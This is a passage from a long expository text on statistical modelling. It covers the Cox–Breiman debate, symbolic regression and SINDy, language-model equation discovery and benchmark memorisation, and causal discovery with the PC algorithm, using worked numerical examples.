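| Adequate fit | A goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.29, so the recorded deaths did not contradict the model. |

The same study shows why Cox put fit last. The team also fitted the model to the deaths together with a tissue survey, which had found abnormal protein in one of 8,318 stored appendixes. This version fitted adequately too, with a p-value of 0.32, but the best estimate of future deaths rose from 40 to 100 and the upper limit from 540 to 2,600. Choosing between the forecasts required a judgement about whether the test detects early infection and whether people with positive appendixes will ever fall ill. Later surveys made positive results harder to interpret, because they found some in appendixes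 from before 1980, when nobody had yet documented BSE.

In *Applied statistics*, a later overview of the subject, Cox (2007) asks that a parameter of interest largely keep its interpretation when the analyst changes the model a little. The coefficient of variable 8, which differed greatly between two of Breiman's equations, would not meet this requirement.

Rudin objects that analysts can never be certain which variables belong in the generating process or what form it takes, and cannot verify their assumptions when many models fit equally well. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, agrees that such certainty is impossible but argues that a data model can be useful without it. His example is a study of the *Federalist* papers, 85 essays supporting the American Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. Frederick Mosteller and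 David Wallace counted 165 selected words and modelled each author's use of each word with a negative binomial distribution, which lets counts vary more than a Poisson distribution does. The evidence favoured Madison decisively for ten papers and strongly for the other two. Nobody believes Madison actually chose his words this way, but the study is convincing because Mosteller and Wallace then looked for ways their result could be wrong, for example by checking the effects of correlation between words and of problems in the data.

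### Why Cox rejected automatic selection

Automatic model selection adds or drops variables by a fixed rule, for instance until no remaining variable has a p-value above 5%. Cox wrote that such methods "are to be shunned", and his 2007 article gives the reasons, which apply when the analyst wants to interpret the model rather than only predict with it.

One reason is that the rule ignores why each variable is there. Suppose researchers studying whether a drug speeds recovery estimate its effect at 0.3, with a standard error of 0.2. The effect is not significant, so the rule drops the drug from the equation. This discards the researchers' answer, which was the estimate with its 95% interval, from about −0.1 to 0.7. Cox calls it absurd to exclude a variable that represents a key objective because its effect was insignificant. The choice of background variables, such as age, matters less to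 him as long as it avoids major bias and the drug's estimated effect stays stable.

A selection procedure also usually returns only one model, but readers should usually know about others that fit essentially as well. Cox and Heather Battey later developed this idea into confidence sets of models. Cox also thought it implausible that everything in a complex system is linear, so the analyst should test for curves and interactions at some stage. He did not want the smallest possible model, because a simple answer is useful only if it is also secure.

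Cox made an exception for cases where automatic selection is "absolutely unavoidable", but the analyst must then examine carefully how it affects the final conclusions. In the drug example, the analyst could keep the drug in every equation, let the procedure choose different sets of background variables, and check whether the estimate stays near 0.3.

Cox argued that, even for prediction, the usual selection methods rarely account for whether the equation will stay stable under the changes likely to occur when people use it repeatedly.

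### Where Cox gave ground

Cox conceded, "somewhat against the grain", that a directly empirical black box is sometimes better than a model of the process. His examples were short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. In both, the future closely resembles the recent past, and forecasters soon find out how wrong they were. The main issues are then whether the predictor remains stable and when to recalibrate it.

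A third commentator on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, had evidence on how well a model's predictions hold up over time. He built a logistic regression with 162 weights to predict which customers would fall behind on payments. It beat a smaller traditional model on the usual test sample and on samples from one, two and three years later. His company still rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months.

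Cox was more doubtful about Vapnik's theorem, which bounds the error of a boundary that separates two classes perfectly. In his experience, perfect separation often occurs when there are many variables, and the boundary is then unstable. If 100 cases are assigned to classes by coin toss, a flat boundary in 49 variables separates them perfectly half the time. Testing on new cases would show at once that this boundary fails, but cross-validation might not reveal that a boundary will shift in the next data set. Cox left this question to be settled by experience, and expected Breiman's methods to "emerge triumphant" wherever the boundary was stable.

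Cox also conceded that a false hypothesis about the process can still lead to progress, citing biological cases collected by W. I. B. Beveridge in 1952. A familiar example is the theory that foul air causes cholera, which encouraged Victorian reformers to build sewers that kept waste out of drinking water. Cox saw the usefulness of false hypotheses as a reason not to give up on hypothesised processes, as he thought Breiman had. It also means that practical success does not prove a hypothesis true.

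### Efron's two warnings

Bradley Efron, the Stanford statistician whose hepatitis data Breiman had reanalysed, had two rules about new methods, one of which was "New methods always look better than old ones." Comparing methods honestly is very hard because researchers can easily choose examples that favour the new method or put less effort into tuning the old one. Hoadley's logistic regression, for instance, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built for the same data. The early results on gene perturbations also looked better until researchers compared the networks with simple sums and averages.

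Efron's other rule was "Complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones." Statisticians can easily check how efficiently a logistic regression uses the data, but analysing the limitations of a support vector machine takes far more work. He argued that methods with more adjustable parameters than data points must accept some bias in return for less variance, and that statisticians had little theory for biased estimates. He welcomed the new methods but wanted more theory about them.

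Breiman answered that he had gone to a 1992 neural network conference as a sceptic but was won over, because speakers kept reporting better accuracy on test sets than he had ever seen. This does not fully answer the first warning, since the speakers themselves had chosen the problems and the rival methods.

Efron also corrected Breiman's account of the hepatitis data, which explained the unstable selections by saying that variables 12 and 17 replaced each other. One or the other appeared in 60% of the bootstrap samples, but variable 19 appeared in 59%. Variables 12 and 17 may well have replaced each other, but this does not make them clearly more important than variable 19.

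### Breiman's rejoinder to Cox

Breiman accepted more of Cox's argument than their reputations suggest. He said he had never worked on a project that began with a lot of data and no objective. He considered data models appropriate where scientists know the mechanism well enough to specify everything but the parameters. He also thought it reasonable to combine the available data with scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject when officials must decide before enough data exist. He quoted Cox's passage on v-CJD and X-rays and said he agreed with it.

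Breiman objected that Cox allowed algorithmic models only short-term forecasting, and ignored both pattern recognition and what a random forest can reveal about the data. He also criticized an example from Cox and Wermuth's book, a pilot study of glucose control in 68 diabetes patients with seven explanatory variables. Cox and Wermuth had checked their linear regressions with residual plots and reported an R² of 0.34, which they called reasonably large for the field, but they did not report accuracy on new cases. The criticism is partly justified, because with 68 patients, a regression on seven irrelevant variables would produce an R² of about 7/67, or 0.10, on average. Breiman tried to obtain one of the book's data sets for a rival analysis but could not get it in time.

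Breiman granted that Cox could build an illuminating model from a small sample with a few variables. But astronomers now had databases of two billion objects, and geneticists had thousands of variables for each patient. Breiman thought that starting with a formal model was no longer tenable for many of the most interesting problems.

Breiman also defended his picture of mainstream statistics. Cox had in mind the careful work of experts, whereas Breiman was counting everyone who analysed data with standard software. He guessed that these people outnumbered the experts by at least 100 to 1.

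### Pearl's reading: neither culture was causal

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal models, first thought Breiman was distinguishing models that describe data from models of the process behind them. After rereading Breiman's paper, Pearl (2020) changed his mind in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*. He now thinks both cultures describe data, one with models people can interpret and the other with models they can't. On this reading, Breiman gave no advice on guiding an intervention, and Cox and Efron noticed the omission. Pearl supports this by quoting Cox's aim of finding descriptions that are "potentially causal". He leaves out the rest of the sentence, where Cox adds that causality is at best somewhat tentative and that one type of study can rarely establish it.

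Pearl proposes a division of labour in which a causal model determines what to estimate and a black box does the estimating. Process C, in which general health Z affects both exercise and mood, shows how this works. Suppose researchers have measured health. A learner can then estimate the expected mood for any combination of exercise and health,

f(x, z) = −0.3x + z.

Under the causal model, the effect of setting exercise to 2 is the average of f(2, z) over the health of the whole population. Average health is 0, so this average is −0.6. Averaging only over people who already exercise at level 2, whose average health is 1.8, would give −0.6 + 1.8 = 1.2, the misleading figure from before. Both averages use the same learned f, so its predictive accuracy can't show which average is correct. Zhao points out that the correct one has the same formula as the partial dependence plot, a common tool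 for interpreting black-box models.

The example also shows a limit of the proposal. Almost nobody of average health exercises at level 2 in process C, so a random forest would have practically no cases to learn f(2, 0) from. The analyst would have to assume the relation stays linear or collect different data.

The statistician Ying Nian Wu suggested to Pearl that causal models make predictions too, about what will happen after someone sets a variable. Pearl replied that calling everything prediction hides what information each question requires.

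### Disagreements about goals and about facts

Cox and Breiman disagree much less once the goal of the analysis is clear. A bank that wants to rank next month's loan applicants can judge a model by its errors on held-out cases, but Breiman never claimed that this would work for a government considering a cut in X-rays, and it would not. They also meant different people by "mainstream" statisticians, as Breiman noticed. Even on automatic model selection, their positions are closer than they seem, because Cox's strongest objections concern interpretation and Breiman's successes were mostly in prediction.

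They did disagree about whether accuracy is a guide to mechanism. Breiman told Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith people can have in the variables it identifies as important. This can't hold in general if "important" means causal, as the exercise-and-mood example shows. It could still be a useful rule of thumb in some fields, but that is an empirical question. Kass doubts it for most of science, because cross-validation treats the test data as equivalent to the new data scientists care about, whereas lasting results are the ones researchers confirm in a variety of related situations.

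Cox and Breiman also differed over what usually holds an analysis back. Cox suspected that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than poor methods do. Breiman had found a good example himself when he studied a proposed adjustment of the 1990 American census. After reading thousands of pages of evaluation documents, he concluded that bad data largely explained the adjustment estimates, and wrote that no amount of statistical modelling could have settled the matter. The Fragile Families Challenge, where elaborate methods gained little, also supports Cox's view. But in letter recognition, a better method eliminated most of the errors made on the same data.

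Whether Cox's approach is feasible depends on how much people already know about the process. Epidemiologists in 2003 could write down the steps from an infected cow to a patient's death, even if they knew some of the quantities poorly. Breiman had no comparable account of how 4,682 genes were related to three classes of lymphoma.

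## The case for recovering equations from data

In 1618, Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. He had no theory of gravity and worked from tables of observations. Newton explained the law almost seventy years later. Researchers in equation discovery want algorithms to do what Kepler did. Like Breiman, they start without a model of the process, but they want to find the law itself as well as predict accurately.

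Kepler's third law shows why someone might want the formula. A planet whose distance from the Sun is a times the Earth's has a period of T = a√a years.

| Planet | Distance a | Period T | a√a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.87 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 29.45 |

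Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, at a distance of 19.19 astronomical units from the Sun. The formula gives it a period of 84.1 years, and the actual period is 84.0 years. A random forest trained on the six planets already known could never predict more than Saturn's 29.5 years, because it averages the periods in its training data. The formula has no adjustable constants, so it could hardly fit those six planets this closely by accident.

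### How symbolic regression searches

Symbolic regression treats a formula as a tree. In the tree for a√a, multiplication is at the top, with one branch to a and another to a square root, which has its own branch to a. Any formula built from a fixed set of operations has a tree like this, so a program can change a formula by changing its tree.

The usual search method is genetic programming, which John Koza developed in the early 1990s. The program starts with a population of random trees and measures how well each fits the data. It copies the better ones with random changes, called mutations, which replace a node, add a branch or remove one. It also swaps branches between trees. Suppose the population contains a + √a, which wrongly gives the Earth a period of two years. A mutation that turns the plus sign into a multiplication sign produces Kepler's law, and the error almost vanishes.

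*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used open-source program that evolves several populations of formulas and adds two steps to the evolutionary loop. It simplifies the formulas, for example turning a + a + a into 3a, and it adjusts their constants numerically. Without this adjustment, the search might throw away a formula with the right structure because its constants were still wrong.

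Programs use evolutionary search because there are too many possible formulas to try them all. With one variable, one adjustable constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are about 2.8 million expression trees with five operations and 36 trillion with ten, though many of these are the same formula written differently. Because an evolutionary search tries only some of them, it can miss the right formula even when the data would clearly favour it.

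The program also has to balance error against complexity, since a long enough formula can fit anything. It keeps the best formula it has found at each size. For the six planets, with arithmetic and square roots allowed, the list begins like this:

| Formula | Nodes | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 8.6 |
| T = 2.84a | 3 | 2.1 |
| T = a√a | 4 | 0.003 |

Such a list is called a Pareto front. Here the choice is easy, because one extra node cuts the error by a factor of several hundred and nothing longer could improve much on 0.003. With noisy data the error usually declines gradually, so someone has to decide how complex a formula to accept. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026), a study in cosmology, replaces PySR's choice of formula with its own. It first discards formulas that don't depend on the input or that contain a constant above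 100. It then selects either the remaining formula with the lowest error or the "knee", the simplest one with an error within 10% of the lowest. Both rules are reasonable, but they can select different formulas from the same data.

### Conservation laws and hidden structure

The review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson with using symbolic regression in 2009 to recover conservation laws from recorded motion. A conservation law identifies a quantity that stays constant as a system changes, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Searching only for expressions that stay constant fails, because trivial ones, such as the number 5, also qualify.

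Schmidt and Lipson's solution was to require each candidate to predict how the measured variables change relative to one another. For a pendulum of length L at angle θ, turning at speed ω, the conserved quantity is

E = ω²/2 − (g/L) cos θ,

where g is the strength of gravity. If E is constant, ω must change with θ at the rate

dω/dθ = −(g/L) sin θ / ω,

which the program can compare with the recorded motion. The number 5 implies no such rate, so it fails the test.

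AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, shortens the search by looking for structure first. It trains a neural network to approximate the unknown function, then tests the network for patterns. If adding the same amount to two inputs never changes the output, the function depends only on their difference, and the program can replace two variables with one. It also looks for parts of the formula that it can solve separately. The program recovered all 100 equations in a set drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for earlier software. These steps work because the laws of physics are full of symmetries and separable parts, and they would not shorten the search for a formula that had neither.

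### SINDy: choosing terms from a library

Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced a different method in 2016 for finding laws that describe change over time. In sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, the user lists terms that might occur in the equation, and a regression picks out the few that are needed.

Take a population x that grows according to dx/dt = x − x², where 1 is the largest population its surroundings can sustain. The analyst doesn't know this equation and only has readings of x, taken every 0.01 units of time. SINDy first estimates the rate of change at each moment by subtracting the previous reading from the next one and dividing by 0.02. This step magnifies measurement error. If the readings are accurate to 0.0001, the estimated rate can be off by 0.0002/0.02, or 0.01. Suppose it gives these values:

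| x | True dx/dt | Estimated dx/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.01 |

The analyst then chooses a library of candidate terms, here 1, x, x² and x³, and regresses the estimated rates on all four. The least-squares result is

dx/dt = 0.01 + 0.91x − 0.88x² − 0.04x³.

This equation passes exactly through all five estimates, errors included. SINDy now deletes every term whose coefficient is below a threshold, say 0.1, and fits the remaining terms again. The constant and the cubic term disappear, and the second regression gives

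dx/dt = 1.003x − 1.003x².

Neither coefficient is below the threshold, so the procedure stops. With more terms, it might take several rounds. The shorter equation fits the estimates slightly worse than the first one but is much closer to the true equation, because without the extra terms it can no longer fit the errors in the estimates.

The result depends on where the data lie. Suppose the analyst has the same four-term library and errors of the same size, but has only observed populations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with estimated rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.08. The first regression now gives

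dx/dt = 0.04 + 0.61x − 0.06x² − 0.63x³.

SINDy deletes the constant, but it also deletes the quadratic term, which belongs in the law, and ends with 0.71x − 0.77x³. This wrong equation matches all five estimates to within about 0.03, but at x = 2 it gives a rate of −4.7 instead of the true −2. Over the narrow range, x² and x³ have similar shapes, so small errors are enough to make the regression substitute x³ for x². Starting one population above its sustainable size would have prevented the mistake. In some newer benchmarks, including the NewtonBench tasks that *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes, the agent chooses such experiments itself.

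### A law that is missing from the library

SINDy can only return combinations of the terms in its library. Suppose the true law is

dx/dt = x/(1 + x),

in which growth levels off as x increases. The library of powers does not contain this function, but for small x the cubic x − x² + x³ approximates it well. At x = 0.1 both give 0.091. Throughout the range from 0 to 0.2 they differ by less than 0.0014, so held-out data from that range would hardly reveal the substitution. At x = 3 the cubic gives 21 and the true rate is 0.75.

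An analyst who suspected that growth levels off could put this law within SINDy's reach. Multiplying both sides by 1 + x and rearranging gives

dx/dt = x − x·(dx/dt),

so the library needs only one more term, the product of x and its own rate of change. Nothing in the data from 0 to 0.2 would have prompted the analyst to add it, however. The idea would have to come from knowing something about populations.

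*Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) offers some protection by checking how candidate formulas behave at the edges of the data. It fits a quadratic curve near each edge and rejects candidates whose derivatives differ too much from the curve's. This should catch formulas that already turn sharply at the edge. Telling the cubic from the true law here would take very precise data, because their slopes at x = 0.2 are 0.72 and 0.69.

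### The noise above which a formula is lost

Even with the right operations and a perfect search, noise can hide a formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out how much noise this takes. They compare formulas by description length, the amount of information needed to write down both the formula and the data with its help. For a formula with k parameters and N data points it is approximately

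(N/2) ln s² + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p + constant,

where s² is the formula's average squared error and p is its probability before anyone has seen the data. The first term penalises bad fit and the second penalises extra parameters. The third penalises formulas that seemed unlikely to begin with. To set p, the team counted how often each operation occurs in a collection of published equations, so a formula with many operations starts at a disadvantage. Under these assumptions, the formula with the shortest description is also the most probable one.

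The true formula therefore competes with very simple ones, such as "y is constant". Let V be the variance of the true formula's values over the data and s² the variance of the noise. The constant fits worse, with an average squared error of s² + V, but its description saves Δ because it contains no operations, and it has only one parameter. On average the two tie when

N ln(1 + V/s²) = 2Δ + (k − 1) ln N.

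If the noise is any larger, the data favour the constant over the true formula. For a formula with V = 1, Δ = 10 and three parameters, the limit is a noise level s of about 1.7 with 100 data points and about 16 with 10,000. These are upper bounds, since the data may favour a third formula over the true one at a lower noise level. Above the bound, according to Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. A guess might still be correct, but the data would give no reason to prefer it.

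The team tested this by generating data from known formulas with two inputs between −2 and 2. For one formula, they created 40 data sets of 100 points at each noise level. Up to a noise level of about 0.6, the true formula always had the shortest description. Above that, other formulas had shorter descriptions on some of the data sets, and above 2 they did on nearly all. At about 3, most of the formulas their search visited were trivial, such as a constant.

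These experiments also support using formulas as predictors. At low noise, the selected formula's error on new data was no larger than the noise itself, which is the best any predictor can do. A neural network's error stopped falling once the noise dropped below a certain level, because the network had to interpolate between the data points. Random forests did much worse than the network. At high noise, the selected formulas were wrong but still predicted about as well as the true one would have, since nearly all the error came from noise.

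The conditions were favourable, because the main experiments used two formulas drawn from the same probabilities that the search assumed, and the noise was normally distributed. With real data, there may be no short formula to find. Still, the result shows that enough data will always reveal a formula of this kind, because the noise limit rises without bound as N grows. In the exercise-and-mood example, no amount of data could distinguish process A from process B, but the task here is only to find how y varies with x. Given data from either process, a search would return the same formula, mood = 0.6 × exercise.

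The limit also depends on what the analyst knows. If subject knowledge made the true formula less surprising and so reduced Δ from 10 to 2, the limit with 100 points would rise from 1.7 to about 2.7.

### Remembering a formula instead of finding it

Since about 2024, researchers have used large language models to propose formulas. In LLM-SR, the model writes the structure of an equation as a short program and a numerical routine fits the constants. More recent systems are agents, which also run their own analyses of the data before proposing a formula. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing the data-analysis tool from an agent called SR-Scientist cut the share of problems it fitted closely from 63.6% to 35.7% with one language model. On twelve problems, the paper's own agents recovered more of the true equations than PySR, LLM-SR, SR-Scientist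 or a version of the same agents that could not run experiments.

Language models make the results harder to interpret because their training data includes textbooks. Given columns labelled mass 1, mass 2, distance and force, a model can write down Newton's law of gravity from the labels alone. *LLM-ACES* (2026) tested for this by repeatedly showing a model its best equation so far and that equation's error, then asking for new candidates. The model exactly matched 31 of 120 equations from Feynman's lectures, which the paper attributes largely to recall. When the researchers replaced the variable names in another set of equations with labels such as x₀ and x₁, the error stopped falling at a higher level.

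A formula recalled from memory may be useful to a scientist, but it is not evidence that the system could find a law nobody has written down, which is the aim of equation discovery.

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues released LLM-SRBench in 2025 to make memorised answers less useful. Its first part, LSR-Transform, rearranges known equations so that a different variable becomes the one to predict. Instead of the gravitational force, for example, the task might ask for the distance,

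r = √(G m₁ m₂ / F).

The second part, LSR-Synth, adds invented terms to established equations from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The best system in the original tests recovered the right formula in only 31.5% of cases.

Agents now do far better on the transformed equations. *AutoSR* (2026) reports recovering the exact equation in all six problems its authors selected, taking six to sixteen minutes for each. SRHarness, a system from Tsinghua University, has the highest score on the whole set, recovering 94% of the formulas, compared with 62% for SR-Scientist. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes SRHarness as a framework around a language model. The framework supplies standard tools for fitting, searching and evaluating, keeps a permanent record of candidate formulas with the evidence for each, and controls whether the search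 continues, branches or restarts.

But rearranging an equation doesn't stop a model from remembering it. A model that recognises masses, a distance and a force can recall Newton's law and solve it for r. The Tsinghua group therefore also removed the scientific background and the meanings of the variables:

| System | Language model | Formulas recovered without names |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% |
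| SR-Scientist | not stated | 40% |
| Codex, a general coding agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 68% |

SRHarness and the first Codex entry used the same language model, so the difference between 73% and 21% must come from how the system organises the search. A stronger model made up most of that difference without any special framework. Reducing SRHarness to an agent with only a tool for running code lowered recovery from 79% to 68%.

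Removing the names lowered SRHarness's score by 21 percentage points. Memorisation explains only part of that drop, because names also carry legitimate information. For example, two variables that are both masses probably play the same role. Memory may also have contributed to the 73%, because an agent may notice after some analysis that x₁ depends on the square root of a product divided by x₄, and recognise the rest of the formula. But an agent given only columns of numbers still has to learn at least that much from them. The same group built a benchmark, MechBench, to test separately whether agents find the mechanism behind a formula.

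Another difficulty with LSR-Synth is that a formula can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar parts. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a simple competitor with no language model. It mechanically combined each task's variables with standard operations into a list of 10 to 60 candidate terms, then added terms to a formula one at a time, much as an analyst might with SINDy's library. In other runs, a language model proposed the terms, or the list contained only powers and products. The researchers counted a task as fitted if the formula's predictions were within 1% of the true value at more than 95% of the test points.

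| Source of candidate terms | Tasks fitted | Correct structure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 78% | 20% |
| Language model, variables named | 50% | 8% |
| Language model, variables anonymous | 41% | 3% |
| Standard list and language model, variables named | 77% | 19% |
| Powers and products only | 28% | 2% |
| Powers and products and language model, variables named | 58% | 10% |

The language model's knowledge helped a lot when the list of functions lacked important ones, but it didn't help when the list was complete. A system's high score on LSR-Synth is therefore weak evidence that it has contributed scientific knowledge. Yao and colleagues limit this conclusion to the tasks and lists they tested.

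The last column matters more for the claim that algorithms can recover the law itself. The standard list fitted 78% of the tasks but had the right structure in only 20%. A structure counted as right only if a language model judged the formula correct ten times out of ten, a rule that probably rejects some correct formulas. A purely numerical test also found a large gap, since only 40% of the formulas stayed almost exact both inside and outside the range of the training data. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of equation discovery should count recovered formulas, because prediction accuracy makes sense for interpolation but can mislead about whether a program has found the true model.

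### What the user has already supplied

Equation discovery starts without a theory of the process, but not without information. Kepler's law again shows how much the user provides.

The user chooses the variables. The table of planets contains distances and periods, but not masses, colours or moons. An algorithm cannot use a quantity nobody recorded, but it can sort useful columns from useless ones. The test problems in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) require this by hiding the relevant variables among 16 columns.

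The user also chooses the coordinates. Astronomers on Earth see planets as points that move across the sky and sometimes reverse direction. Kepler could use distances from the Sun because Copernicus had already put the Sun at the centre. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* builds its tasks around the difficulty of finding the right coordinates. Its equations look complicated until the agent shifts or rescales an input, or combines several inputs into a distance from a centre.

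Even units can decide the result. If the analyst in the SINDy example had recorded the population as a percentage z of its sustainable size, the law would be

dz/dt = z − 0.01z².

A threshold of 0.1 would then delete the quadratic term and leave a model in which the population grows forever. Careful users rescale their variables first, but the rescaling is also their choice.

The allowed operations determine which formulas the search can consider. PySR's *API Reference* lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as the defaults. No finite combination of these equals a√a, so PySR could not find Kepler's law from these data until the user added the square root or a general power.

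Lastly, the user prefers short formulas. The threshold in SINDy, the node count in PySR and the probability p in description length all express this preference. A formula's length also depends on the operations used to write it. Kepler's law has four nodes when written with a square root and three when written as a power. Preferring short formulas has worked well in physics, but a cell or an economy may not follow a short equation.

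Language models are taking over some of these choices. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents decide which variables, operations, structural limits and starting formulas to pass to PySR. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the model reads a sample of the data and, where known, the meanings of the variables, then chooses from a list of permitted operations. This saves the user work and may produce better choices than a default setting. But much of the information still comes from outside the data set, in this case from the scientific writing the model was trained on.

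Supporters of equation discovery can reply that these assumptions amount to much less than a theory. Someone who allows four operations, and formulas that use ten operations each, has ruled out very little and must use the data to pick one tree among 36 trillion. Choosing among that many takes about 45 yes-or-no answers, and nearly all of them come from the data. Cox's epidemiologists, by contrast, had to write down every step from infected cattle to human deaths before they could fit anything.

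The reply is good when the true law is among the formulas the search can reach, as Kepler's is once the square root is allowed. When it isn't, the search still returns its best candidate, as SINDy would return a cubic for x/(1 + x). The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this dependence on prior choices. The user can test the candidate on new data from outside the original range, as astronomers could with Kepler's law after Uranus was discovered.

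## The case for recovering causal structure from data

A formula from symbolic regression may predict well without showing which variable causes which. Researchers in causal discovery want an algorithm that takes a table of observations and returns a graph of causes and effects, without running an experiment or relying on a theory of the subject.

Experiments are often too expensive, too risky or unethical, as Yi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*. Even where experiments are possible, a causal graph learned from existing data could show which ones are most worth running. Causal discovery began with the observation that the pattern of correlations among three or more variables sometimes indicates the direction of causation, which the correlation between two variables alone cannot do.

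### Causal graphs and independence

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow to it from each of its direct causes, which are called its parents. Most methods assume that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Each variable also has an equation that determines its value from its parents and its own noise term.

Suppose rain makes the soil moist, moist soil raises wheat yield, and rain affects yield in no other way. The causal graph is rain → moisture → yield. Rain and yield are correlated, but among fields with equally moist soil, rain carries no information about yield. This follows from the Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable except its own direct and indirect effects. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, note that the condition holds if equations with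 independent noise describe the process. But assuming that such equations exist is a substantial commitment.

The noise terms will usually not be independent if the graph leaves out a common cause of two of its variables. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no such common cause is missing.

With the Markov condition, an analyst can work out from a graph which variables must be independent. Going the other way, from data to graph, also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. If A and B are connected only through C, there are three possibilities:

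| Graph | A and B overall | A and B when C is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | dependent | independent |
| A ← C → B | dependent | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | dependent |

In the last row, C is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. In the earlier mechanic example, a car's failure to start is a collider because a flat battery and a broken starter can each cause it.

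The first two graphs imply the same independences, and so does a chain running from B to A. Graphs that share all their independences form a Markov equivalence class, and independence tests cannot distinguish them. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) state in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that such graphs have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not themselves connected. These classes vary a lot in size. A chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 graphs, one for each variable that could be the starting point, while the collider in the table is the only graph in its class.

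### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm, named after their first names, in 1991. It uses independence tests to build a causal graph edge by edge. Comparing every possible graph would be impractical, since ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

Suppose yield Y depends on rain R and fertiliser F, and the farmer spreads fertiliser without regard to the weather. R and F each have variance 1, and Y = R + F + noise of variance 1, with everything normally distributed. The PC algorithm receives only the three columns of numbers.

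It starts with an edge between every pair and tests each pair for independence. The correlation is 0 between R and F and 0.58 for the other two pairs, so PC deletes the edge between R and F. It then tests the remaining edges again with the third variable held fixed. For linear relations with normal noise, this means computing a partial correlation, for example

ρ(R, Y | F) = (ρ_RY − ρ_RF · ρ_YF) / √[(1 − ρ_RF²)(1 − ρ_YF²)],

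which is the correlation between R and Y among fields with the same amount of fertiliser. It comes to 0.71, and the partial correlation of F and Y given R is the same, so both edges stay. With more variables, PC goes on to hold two fixed at once, then three, and so on.

Next PC looks for colliders. R and F are both connected to Y but not to each other, and they were independent without holding Y fixed. In the table, only a collider behaves this way, so PC draws R → Y ← F. (With yield fixed, R and F have a partial correlation of −0.5, because a field that reached the same yield with less rain probably had more fertiliser.)

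PC then uses these arrows to orient other edges. Our three-variable example has no edges left to orient, so we add a fourth variable, the amount of grain in store, which depends on the yield. PC finds an edge between yield and store, and finds that rain and store are independent once yield is fixed. If the arrow ran from store to yield, yield would be a collider between rain and store, and fixing it would make them dependent. The arrow must therefore run from yield to store.

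PC has found that rain affects yield and not the reverse, without an experiment or any knowledge of farming. For rain → moisture → yield, it would correctly remove the edge between rain and yield but leave the other two edges without arrows. If all the assumptions hold and every test gives the right answer, PC finds the correct equivalence class, and *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2026) notes that its output is then as informative as possible. A related algorithm, FCI, also allows for hidden common causes.

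### Orienting an edge with non-normal noise

PC's tests use only independences, but data can contain other evidence of direction. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise N is also 1 or −1, and X causes Y through Y = X + N. There are four equally likely cases:

| X | N | Y | Y − X | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
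| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1, and the residual Y − X is the noise, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and the residual X − Y/2. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, since it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and nonzero when Y is 0. If the true relation is linear with independent noise, only X → Y is possible.

When X and N are normal, each residual is independent of its predictor, so the asymmetry disappears. That is why the two processes in the exercise-and-mood example fit the data equally well. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem shows that, among linear relations like this one, only normal variables have this symmetry.

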